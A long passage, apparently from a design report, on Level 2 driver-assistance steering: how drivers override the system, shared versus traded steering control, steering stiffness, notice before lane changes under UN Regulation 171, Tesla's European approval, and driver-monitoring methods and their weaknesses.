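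Suspending automated steering when the driver intervenes can also cause problems. If the car follows a leftover road marking towards the next lane, the driver can steer it back and relax, but the system may then resume and follow the same marking again. A driver steering round a cyclist may briefly ease off the wheel halfway through, and a system that resumes too early will pull the car back towards the cyclist. A longer wait reduces this risk but gives the driver more time to wrongly believe that the system has already resumed.

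Making the driver turn automated steering back on after every override avoids these surprises but brings back the problem that Autopilot had. A reasonable compromise is to suspend automated steering during small corrections and resume it only when the car is settled in its lane. After a large or sudden correction, which suggests that the system was wrong, the driver should have to turn it back on. In both cases, a sound should mark when automated steering stops and when it returns, because a driver who is looking at the road may miss a symbol on the dashboard.

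Whether automated steering and speed control should end together depends on the driver's input. Braking should leave the steering on, at least until the driver's hands are on the wheel. If a steering input cancels automated steering entirely, there is a strong case for gradually ending speed control too, so that the car does not leave the road at full speed with an unaware driver. UNECE does not require this, because its ban on switching to another system applies when the driver turns the system off, and accidentally nudging the wheel does not count as turning it off.

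### Taking turns or steering together

All of these designs use traded control, in which either the driver or the automation steers at any given time. In haptic shared control, both apply torque to the same steering wheel, and the car follows the combined torque. The driver can feel which way the automation is steering and make small corrections without switching it off. This works only while the driver is holding the wheel, so it does not suit hands-free driving.

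George and colleagues compared the two kinds of control in their simulator experiment on silent failures while overtaking. The 24 participants drove a winding two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly had to pass slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. Each participant completed four trials with each kind of control, and in every trial the automation at some point steered across the path of a motorcyclist.

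In traded control, a driver torque above 0.2 N m reduced the automation's authority to zero. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, this is a force of about 1 N, one-fiftieth of the UN ceiling. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again. In shared control, the automation kept applying torque, and the driver had to apply more to override it.

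Drivers reacted to the failures sooner with shared control, by a large margin of 1.33 standard deviations. They also used less peak force, and their minimum time to collision with the motorcycle was somewhat longer. The experiment gave no evidence of a difference in how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other over the whole trial.

Some of the gap in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In shared control, they looked for the moment when the driver and the automation began to push in opposite directions, and in traded control for the moment when authority passed to the driver. They also told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and every automated trial included a failure, so participants had no time to grow complacent. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university. They had no pedals, and the version of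 traded control they used gave no audible warning. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not a general conclusion about the two kinds of control.

After the drive, participants complained about steering forces that opposed their intentions and about the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failures tended to rate their control higher, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A manufacturer therefore cannot use drivers' feeling of control as evidence that they would intervene in time.

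### Stiff steering and false swerves

When the driver and the automation share control, the designer must decide how hard the automation should push on the steering wheel. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. While they were travelling at 60 km/h, a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle moved into the lane about one second ahead, and the automation swerved left to avoid it.

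The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 16. In two groups, the steering wheel stayed connected to the car, and the automation pushed it towards its target angle like a spring. The soft version applied 5.96 N m for each radian between the actual and target angles, and the stiff version applied 18.46 N m. In the third group, the automation disconnected the steering wheel during the swerve, so turning it had no effect on the car.

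Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly. In the last trial, the automation failed. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when the lane ahead was clear. The table gives the number of collisions:

| Steering | Correct swerve | No swerve when needed | False swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
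| Stiff | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Startled drivers tend to resist a sudden movement of the wheel, even when it would prevent a collision. Stiff steering overcame this resistance and prevented most of the collisions that happened with soft steering. But when the automation swerved by mistake, stiff steering also overpowered drivers who were right to resist. Drivers with stiff steering reported that they had recognised the fault but found it hard to override the automation in time.

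When the automation did nothing, it applied no torque, so its stiffness could affect drivers only through the expectations they had formed. The differences in that column were not statistically significant, but drivers in the disconnected group reported that they had relied on the automation and reacted late or not at all.

If the automation is steering toward 30 degrees left and the driver holds the wheel straight, the driver must apply about 16 N against the soft steering and 51 N against the stiff steering, assuming a wheel radius of 0.19 m. The force for the stiff steering is close to the UN limit of 50 N. A system near that limit may therefore comply with the regulation on force while a surprised driver still fails to overrule it in time.

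These results suggest that stiff steering would cause fewer collisions overall than soft steering if fewer than roughly 26% of swerves were false. Stiff steering led to 18 fewer collisions per 100 correct swerves, but 50 more per 100 false ones. The estimate is fragile because each group had only eight drivers in a false swerve. One more or one fewer collision in both groups could move the threshold anywhere from 19% to 42%. The calculation also treats a head-on crash and a collision with a deer as equally bad.

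Even so, it is a serious argument for firm steering in an emergency function that is nearly always right. An earlier section argued that such a function should yield if the driver steers against it, but the 29 collisions with soft steering show that yielding can end in a crash.

A supervised driving system's continuous steering should be easy for the driver to overpower. On an ordinary stretch of road, a driver who turns the wheel against the system usually means to, and the argument for resisting does not apply because there is no obstacle one second ahead.

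Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a system that stiffens the steering when its confidence is high and softens it when its confidence is low. This would help if the system were confident only when it was right. But a system that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle may be highly confident, and the steering would then be stiffest when the driver most needed to overrule it.

### When the driver's input is the danger

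On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The street has a speed limit of 30 mph and ends at a junction where traffic must turn right. The car went straight on and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

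The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or reported whether the car was still steering itself while the pedal was down. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reports. He also said that he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. He faces a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family is suing both him and Tesla (KPRC AM 950, *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash*, 2026).

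The family claims in part that the system failed to detect the end of the road and stop. Tesla's head of AI said the system was not engaged at the time of the crash (TTNews, 2026). The NTSB describes it as engaged but overridden. These states differ for a designer because an overridden system may still be steering and may resume controlling speed when the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator.

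The pedal worked as it would have in a car with no automation, and for good reason. The driver can overrule the system because the system may be wrong about the road. If the system could refuse an input that looked dangerous, it would be relying on the same perception that the driver is there to correct. If the car brakes falsely with a lorry behind it, the driver should be able to press the accelerator and speed up.

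But drivers do not always intend their inputs. A driver may faint with a foot on the pedal, or mistake the accelerator for the brake. The three controls also differ in how much harm a mistaken input can do. Braking by mistake reduces the kinetic energy the car would carry into a crash, while accelerating from 30 to 70 mph multiplies it by more than five.

Pressing the brake should therefore always override the automation. Turning the steering wheel should also override it in ordinary driving, as long as the threshold is high enough to ignore a resting hand. The accelerator should always be able to cancel the system's braking, but a driver escaping a lorry does not need to exceed twice the speed limit. A designer could therefore keep the accelerator override but limit it. For example, if the car is far above the speed limit and the driver monitor detects closed eyes, the car could stop accelerating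 until the driver releases the pedal and presses it again. An unconscious driver would not do that, although someone who had confused the pedals might.

Such a check would sometimes be wrong because it depends on the monitor and on speed-limit data, so it should only withhold further acceleration and never brake the car. It might have helped in Katy if the driver was unconscious when he pressed the pedal, because the monitor might have detected that. If he was trying to make the system go faster, he may have needed a plain warning that the car would not stop for the end of the road while he was pressing the pedal.

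UN Regulation 171, which does not apply in the United States, would not guarantee that warning. It requires the car to show whether the system is active, but the system may stay active throughout an override. The dashboard could therefore show the system as active while the driver's use of the accelerator was preventing it from slowing the car.

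## Giving notice before the car changes lane or turns

Limits on steering give the driver time only after the car has begun to move sideways. If a system wrongly starts a lane change at the highest sideways acceleration UNECE allows for lane changes, a driver on a straight motorway has about 1 second to start steering back before it is too late to keep the tyre from crossing the line. But the system plans its lane changes, so it can announce them, and the driver can check the mirrors while the car is still going straight. With 3 seconds' notice, the driver has about 4 seconds in all. The system cannot give notice of a fault it has not detected, such as the one-degree drift after roadworks.

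### Three ways to start a manoeuvre

UN Regulation 171 defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. UNECE distinguishes three kinds by the driver's part in starting them:

| Kind | How it starts | What the driver must do | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it, unprompted | Check the road, then give the command | The car stays in its lane |
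| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver accepts | Check the proposal, then confirm | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | The system gives notice, then acts | Check during the notice and intervene if necessary | The car changes lane |

A system must not start any of these manoeuvres while it is warning the driver about inattention, or if it detects a risk of collision on the planned path. If it temporarily cannot detect where the driver is looking, it must not take the car out of its lane.

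When a manoeuvre needs the driver's confirmation, the driver must have "sufficient time" to give it. UNECE gives no figure, but the manufacturer has to explain its timing to the approval authority. Even after the driver confirms, the system must check that the target lane is free and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists, so it should cancel a proposal to overtake a lorry that has since turned off.

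The 2024 text requires at least 3 seconds' notice, "where possible", before a manoeuvre that the system initiates. Under the same text, the system is expected to follow national traffic rules in these manoeuvres, while the driver is responsible for the legality of any manoeuvre they command.

### Limits on the lane change

During a lane change, the system should add no more than 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration to what the lane's curve already requires, and the total should not exceed 3.5 m/s². The jerk limit is the same as for lane keeping.

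Under these limits, a car on a straight road can move 3.5 m, from the centre of one lane to the centre of the next, in about 3.4 seconds. In a bend that already requires 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, only 0.5 m/s² remains for a lane change towards the inside, which then takes more than 5 seconds.

Under UNECE rules, a driver approaching from behind in the target lane should also not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind the car that has moved over. If the system has had a clear view of the approaching vehicle, the calculation allows the approaching driver 0.4 seconds to respond after a tyre of the car changing lane crosses the line. For a car changing lane at 110 km/h in front of one doing 130 km/h, the gap must then be at least 38 m.

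If the sensors detect nothing behind, the system has to assume that a vehicle is just beyond their range. It need not assume that the vehicle is travelling faster than 130 km/h, even on a German motorway with no speed limit. A system with a rear detection range of 40 m could therefore treat the lane as clear when it detects nothing. If a car were approaching at 180 km/h and was 45 m behind when the tyre crossed the line, its driver would have to brake at about 5 m/s² to avoid a collision, even with a response time of only 0.4 seconds. The supervising driver has to spot that car in the mirrors.

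### Whether three seconds is enough

UNECE defines a "lane change manoeuvre" as starting when the front tyre crosses the lane marking, and treats the sideways movement before that as an earlier part of the lane change procedure. The direction indicator must flash for at least 3 seconds before the tyre crosses, unless national rules allow less. If a manufacturer also counts the driver's 3 seconds of notice up to the crossing, the car can start moving sideways well before the 3 seconds are up.

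A car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway, with 0.8 m between its tyre and the line, when it begins a smooth lane change that lasts 5 seconds. The tyre reaches the line 1.8 seconds after the car first moves sideways. To keep the tyre inside the line, the driver has to start a firm correction of 3 m/s² within 1.6 seconds of that first movement.

Suppose the driver takes 0.7 seconds to notice and understand the announcement, 1 second to check the mirror, 0.8 seconds to look over the shoulder, and another 0.8 seconds to decide against the lane change and start steering:

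| Time after notice | Driver | If the 3 s end when the car first moves sideways | If the 3 s end when the tyre reaches the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | Turns to the mirror | Going straight | Going straight |
| 1.2 s | Still checking the mirror | Going straight | Starts to move sideways |
| 2.5 s | Finishes looking over the shoulder | Going straight | 0.4 m off course |
| 2.8 s | Deciding | Going straight | Last moment to stay in the lane |
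| 3.0 s | Deciding | Starts to move sideways | Tyre reaches the line |
| 3.3 s | Starts to steer back | Has barely moved | 1.2 m off course |
| 4.6 s | | Last moment to stay in the lane | |

If the notice period ends when the car starts to move sideways, this driver has 1.3 seconds to spare. If it ends when the car reaches the lane line, the driver reacts half a second too late to stay in the lane and misses a car in the middle of the next lane by less than 20 cm.

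*Who Is in Control?*, a post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, says the first amendments to the regulation require the cue at least 3 seconds before any sideways movement. The cue must be continuous and combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. This is the safer rule, and designers should follow it whatever the regulation permits.

Even then, 3 seconds of notice would be too short for some drivers. In the takeover experiment used earlier to estimate slow responses, the mean was also 3.3 seconds, and the estimated 95th percentile was 6.0. If checks before a lane change vary as much, the slowest 5% of drivers would miss the 4.6-second deadline by at least 1.4 seconds. To give 95% of drivers enough time, the notice would have to start about 4.4 seconds before the car moves, during which the car travels 134 m at 110 km/h.

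Longer notice gives the gap in the next lane more time to close. The system has to keep checking the gap and cancel the lane change if necessary, and drivers who see many cancelled announcements may stop checking them. When traffic is approaching quickly from behind, asking the driver to confirm would be better than lengthening the countdown.

A driver can also look in time but misjudge what they see. In the smooth lane change, the car doing 180 km/h is still about 115 m back when the supervising driver is looking in the mirror, 1.2 seconds after the notice. At that distance its image is small, and its speed is hard to estimate.

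Advance notice partly makes up for driving hands-free, because drivers can put their hands back on the wheel while they check the mirror. Designers can make this more likely by including a prompt to hold the wheel.

The designer should also give the driver an easy way to cancel a lane change. Steering against the system or switching it off will work, but both give the driver a new task during the check. Pressing the indicator stalk could instead cancel the lane change and leave the system steering in the original lane. This should work until the tyre reaches the line. After that, finishing the lane change may be safer than turning back, and the driver should choose between them by steering.

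### Turning at a junction

At a junction, a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic may have announced the turn 10 seconds earlier, but the driver still cannot tell which gap it will take. UNECE also lets a system announce a connected series of manoeuvres together, such as a lane change followed by a turn, if the driver can understand the combination.

Suppose the front of the waiting car is 1 m from the oncoming lane, and the car wrongly pulls out at 2 m/s². A driver who brakes after 1 second, at 8 m/s², stops with the front of the car 25 cm inside the lane. If the car pulls out at 1 m/s², the same response stops it 44 cm short of the lane. The system should therefore give a second signal just before it pulls out, and accelerate gently enough for the driver to stop the car before it enters the lane.

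### When silence counts as consent

The best reason to prefer confirmation to notice is that an inattentive driver gets the safer result by default. A driver who misses a proposed lane change stays in the lane and loses a little time behind a lorry. If the car only gives notice before changing lane, a driver who misses the notice has in effect approved the change.

Confirmation loses this advantage if drivers press the button out of habit. Suppose a system wrongly judges the next lane to be clear once in 100,000 lane changes. If drivers catch 90% of these errors during the notice, one dangerous lane change per million remains. If drivers have to confirm and 95% look properly first, that rate halves. If only 80% look properly, it is double the rate with notice alone. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how often drivers look before they confirm, as well as how often they confirm.

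### From a reserved paragraph to hands-off lane changes

The 2024 text of UN Regulation 171 named system-initiated manoeuvres and set the 3-second notice, but left the paragraphs for their detailed requirements blank, marked "Reserved". According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's members voted 41 to 0 in November 2025 for a supplement removing the references, to reduce the risk of misinterpretation.

By then, the first series of amendments (the 01 series) was already in force, covering both system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also proposed requiring cars with either feature to meet the 01 series or a later one, so that manufacturers could not rely on the older steering regulation alone.

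The 02 series also covers manoeuvres that the system starts on roads other than motorways, or while the driver's hands are off the wheel. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted the draft in January 2026. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a car may start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, but the driver's hands must be on the wheel on other roads. ETSC is a road safety group with observer status in the task force that drafts these rules.

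UNECE's members adopted the 02 series in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also tightens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to the approval authorities. The working party submitted corrections for the same vote, including changes on automatic acceleration on roads other than motorways and on tracking system-initiated manoeuvres.

The European Commission (2025) explains that adopted amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months of the official notification. The 02 series therefore cannot take effect before December 2026. January 2027 is more likely, because the 01 series took effect more than six and a half months after the meeting that considered it.

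A proposed supplement to the 01 series would let systems omit hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. When the working party discussed it in May 2026, China's expert said the concept did not fit China's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party sent an amended version to a vote in November.

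### The dispute over manoeuvres the driver did not ask for

In March 2024, manufacturers proposed rules for these manoeuvres through AVERE, whose members include Tesla. Their draft covered what a system should do if it mistakenly steered into a cycle lane. ETSC's *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* treats this passage as a warning sign. A safety engineer would want the passage in the draft, because leaving out a foreseeable error would make the standard worse. But the passage also shows that the manufacturers considered the error foreseeable, and a cyclist may be beside the car when it happens.

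These systems may make driving safer by tiring the driver less, responding faster and preventing some driver errors, all of which the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) lists as possible benefits. A system that watches the rear and sides continuously could also notice a motorcycle that a driver's quick glance would miss. UNECE's rules require a car that can make driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes to also be able to change lane on a motorway when the driver becomes unresponsive, so that it can stop somewhere safer than a live lane.

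In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze (2024) sets out ETSC's case against both features. He objects when the system changes lane for comfort rather than in an emergency, because the driver is then responsible for a manoeuvre they did not choose. He calls the safety benefits hypothetical and argues that a Level 3 system could provide the same ones without depending on a human supervisor. He wants regulators to prohibit hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

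Level 3 has become a less realistic alternative since Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from a model update. Banning these Level 2 features would therefore probably leave most drivers with simpler assistance for now rather than full automation, though that does not make the features safer.

Norway objected that the 02 series brings supervised systems too close to automated driving, but its representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring in the same draft. ETSC's objection is broader. It doubts that monitoring can be enough, because a camera can show that drivers are facing the road but not that they are thinking about it.

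The evidence on hands-off driving is mostly indirect. Mütze cites a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers accustomed to driver-assistance systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. In a 2021 study by Reagan and colleagues, the longer drivers had used the system, the more likely they became to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. These findings support his concern about supervision, but they do not compare systems that require hands on the wheel with systems that do not.

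He also quotes the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that drivers who trust a system too much may fail to intervene even when they see a hazard forming. It cites one study of hands-free systems and one of hands-on systems, so keeping hands on the wheel evidently does not ensure that the driver will decide to correct the car.

The UK review covered 59 academic studies of Level 2 systems, published since 2017. The reviewers set out to compare hands-off with hands-on systems, and system-initiated with driver-initiated manoeuvres. They found that drivers often overestimated what the systems could do and paid less attention than in manual driving, though the evidence on workload was mixed. They warned policymakers against relying too heavily on these studies when considering system-initiated manoeuvres, and called for research specifically on those manoeuvres.

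UNECE's members adopted the 02 series three months after that review appeared. Earlier, when China asked about evidence, the chair of the working party had said that the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. The studies show neither that 3 seconds' notice fails nor that supervising drivers use it to check the road. Until someone tests whether they do, a manufacturer has better grounds for lane changes that the driver confirms than for ones the car starts itself, at least where cyclists and pedestrians share the road.

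### Tesla's approval in Europe

In April 2026, the Netherlands gave preliminary approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Nearly a dozen countries followed, and Italy is the most populous to have begun a rollout, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

The process matches an exemption procedure in EU law for technology that existing rules do not allow. One country can provisionally approve a vehicle for its own roads if the manufacturer shows that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. Other countries may accept that approval while the EU decides whether to authorise it everywhere. Mütze notes that Ford and BMW obtained exemptions for hands-off systems in 2024.

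The Tesla approval raises a larger question than those exemptions did. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC warned that an EU committee could permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's decision. ETSC says the 02 series requires hands on the wheel in both places.

In September, ETSC (2026) asked the EU and its member states to reject two of the system's speed-related functions. It argued that the speed offset, which lets the car exceed the posted limit, breached UN and EU rules. Tesla has since cut the maximum offset from 50% to 10%, tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

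Where the limit is 50 km/h, the car could previously travel at up to 75 km/h and can now reach 55 km/h, so it covers at most 46 m during a 3-second notice instead of 63 m. This leaves the driver more room to intervene. The change may not settle ETSC's legal objection, because UN Regulation 171 prohibits a system from letting the driver set any default offset above the speed limit the system has determined. The regulation allows only technically reasonable tolerances, such as for an inaccurate speedometer.

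The EU committee is due to meet on 15 December 2026, after two earlier meetings ended without a vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval.

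France at first opposed the system, then announced its own tests, and said on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Its transport ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and to respond promptly to drivers' feedback. If that monitoring records which manoeuvres drivers cancel and how soon after the notice, it could provide the direct evidence on system-initiated manoeuvres that the UK reviewers called for.

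## Keeping the driver attentive enough to supervise

Advance notice, easy overrides and gentle steering help only a driver who is paying attention, and a system that rarely makes mistakes gives the driver little reason to pay attention. The designer therefore has to build a system that detects when the driver's attention lapses and restores it, and avoid designs that reduce attention over time.

### The thousandth stop sign

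Researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to keep watching something that hardly ever goes wrong. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman applies this to a hypothetical car that stops for stop signs. If the car stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, Koopman doubts that anyone will be ready to brake when it fails to stop at the thousandth. A driver who passes four stop signs a day would take about eight months to reach the thousandth sign.

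His argument assumes that drivers come to trust a system that works, then watch it less, and so respond too late. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, examined all three assumptions in a simulator. Twenty-two people supervised a hands-free system on a 25-minute city commute five times over 9 to 13 days. The system made no mistakes until the last drive, when it headed for a construction barricade without slowing down or giving a warning. At 30 km/h, the car would hit the barricade 5.8 seconds after passing the speed-limit sign in front of it.

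Drivers trusted the system significantly more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every drive, but their individual glances away tended to get longer over the first four drives. The researchers did not test that trend statistically, and it partly reversed in the fifth drive, perhaps because people expected a surprise in the final session. At the barricade, 19 of the 22 drivers did nothing until they had passed the sign. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two crashed.

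These results support Koopman's claim about trust and, more weakly, his claim about watching. They do not show that experience slowed the drivers down, because no driver met the barricade on a first drive. His conclusion is also too strong for this experiment, since 20 of the 22 drivers avoided the crash, although five drives give a driver far less experience with the automation than a thousand stop signs would.

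In a second study, 23 other people drove the same route with a system that asked them to take over five times per drive, for instance at two-lane left turns or in heavy rain. They trusted the system less, rating it 3.21 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.54 in the first study. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such limits keep drivers watching and improve their interventions. However, the second group already trusted the system less before its first drive, so the limits cannot explain the whole difference.

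Koopman also favours limits that drivers can recognise. He argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights is more dangerous than one that stops at none, because nobody expects the second car to stop. If a limit is a matter of degree, such as how faded a lane marking may be, the car should enforce it, since a driver cannot judge what the camera can still detect.

### What drivers do with the spare attention

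*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared manual driving with Level 2. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and 19 of the studies took place on real roads. The table gives each difference between manual and Level 2 driving as a number of standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

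| Measure | Change with automation on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the driving task | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Secondary tasks, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Secondary tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Secondary tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

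The shift in gaze is the best-supported result. The shift did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished. They did find signs of this for secondary tasks, where only three simulator samples account for most of the effect.

Drivers look away more while their workload stays the same. Vasta and Biondi suggest that this is because drivers regulate their own workload, getting bored and finding something else to do when driving demands less of them.

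The evidence that vigilance falls during a drive is mixed. In three of the studies, drivers' reactions to a simple signal slowed more over time with automation than without it, in one case after 40 minutes. Two others found signs of the opposite.

### A month with the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for a month, which is closer to ordinary use. Mütze cites the first of these studies, by Reagan and colleagues, against hands-off driving. In it, ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. After a month, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*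 (2020). With ten drivers, the size of these increases is very uncertain.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further studies. In one, 29 people in three groups drove the same Volvo model, each group with a different software version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than off. One group did so more than 30% of the time it had the system on.

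The other study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a total of just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 3 miles. Only 72 of these escalated beyond the first reminder, because drivers usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds.

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to give the sensor the input it required, which a manufacturer that looked only at escalations could mistake for greater attentiveness. Video showed drivers looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often around each reminder than before.

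### What each sensor can detect

Autopilot at that time judged attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Other sensors avoid this error but have gaps of their own:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A driver turning the wheel slightly | A hand resting still, or a weight hung on the rim in place of a hand |
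| Touch sensing in the rim | A hand on the wheel, moving or not | Where the driver is looking |
| Head tracking | Which way the driver's face is turned | Eyes lowered to a phone, or closed |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes point and whether they are open | What the driver is thinking about, and sometimes eyes behind sunglasses |
| Response to reminders | A driver who reacts slowly | Lapses between reminders |

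Drivers also try to get around the sensors. Koopman describes people who hold a phone above the steering wheel so that a camera registers them as watching the road. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) therefore recommends combining several methods, including a camera, the driver's steering adjustments and how quickly the driver responds to reminders.

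IIHS also recommends that, when the driver's attention lapses, the car give a brief visual reminder, then add a sound or vibration, and then use all three. If the driver still does not respond, the car should increase the gap to the vehicle ahead and pulse the brakes, and finally slow to a stop with its hazard lights on. IIHS advises manufacturers to adopt all its recommendations, because adopting only some could make a system more dangerous.

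### From the first warning to a stop

UNECE sets time limits for a similar sequence in UN Regulation 171. They apply above 10 km/h. If a driver looks away and never looks back, the system must act no later than this:

| Time since looking away | Action | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Eyes-on request | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Direct control alert, telling the driver to take over at once | 469 m |
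| 18 s | The system begins to stop the car | 650 m |

The total is 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds, because the stop must begin within 10 seconds of the first escalated request. If the car then brakes gently at 2 m/s², it needs another 18 seconds and 326 m to stop. By then it will have travelled almost a kilometre since the driver last looked at the road.

A driver who watches the road with both hands off the wheel gets more time. The system must ask the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds, but it may wait until 10 if it can confirm that the driver is not looking away. It must make a stronger request within another 10 seconds and stop the car within 10 more, for a maximum of 30 seconds. According to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, the older UN Regulation 79 let a system wait 15 seconds before its first warning and 60 before it had to act, and the system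 then switched itself off instead of stopping the car.

The newer limits are still long compared with the time a driver has to correct a fault. In the one-degree drift on the motorway, the tyre reaches the line after 1.5 seconds, long before the first warning is due. The timers limit how long a lapse can last, but they cannot ensure that the driver is watching when a fault begins.

Another weakness is that, under UN Regulation 171, a driver may count as attentive again after looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced back for 0.2 would spend 96% of the time looking elsewhere without reaching the 5-second limit. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy against repeated glances, but does not set a figure.

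Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, does limit the total time a driver can look away. As Nkusi and colleagues applied its protocol, the system warned anyone who looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the driver had to watch the road for 2 seconds to clear the warning. This still lets a driver look away almost a third of the time. The drivers in their simulator looked away about 20% of the time on average, so they could approach the barricade unprepared without breaking either rule.

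A lockout gives drivers a reason to respond before the last stage. IIHS would lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive after one automatic stop or a set number of reminders. UNECE requires a lockout only after more than one such stop has begun, so a driver who sleeps through the whole sequence could wake up in a stationary car and switch the system on again. One stop is a better threshold, because by then the driver has failed to respond to every warning.

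### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

UNECE defines driver disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan or decide safely, or to intervene, but its tests cover only the hands, eyes and head. It acknowledges in the introduction to the regulation that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

Mole and colleagues' listening task made late takeovers more likely even though drivers kept their eyes on the road. A gaze tracker would therefore have rated them as attentive.

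Supervising may also weaken the link between seeing and acting. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that a driver's gaze normally guides the hands, and that this link breaks down when the car steers. It cites an experiment in which drivers looked further ahead during automatic steering but drove less steadily after taking over.

Brain recordings support this. Vasta and Biondi include a road study of 30 drivers by Figalová and colleagues, who played a series of identical sounds with an occasional odd one among them. The drivers rated their workload the same with Level 2 on as in manual driving, but their brains responded less strongly to the sounds with Level 2 on, which suggests that they had less attention to spare for their surroundings.

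Instructions alone cannot keep drivers attentive. According to IIHS, reliable automation makes drivers' minds wander even if they understand its limits and have resolved to concentrate. The designer can instead leave them some of the driving to do. IIHS recommends shared control of the steering, with little resistance near the centre of the lane and firmer support towards its edge, because drivers have to watch the road to steer even a little. It also advises against lane changes without the driver's input.

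### Behaviour that makes supervision harder

The way a system drives and presents itself can make a willing supervisor worse at the job:

| Behaviour | Effect on the driver | Design answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden intentions | Has no plan to compare the car's path with | Show the intended path and what the car is responding to |
| Erratic small corrections | Mistakes a fault for ordinary wandering | Hold a steady line in the lane |
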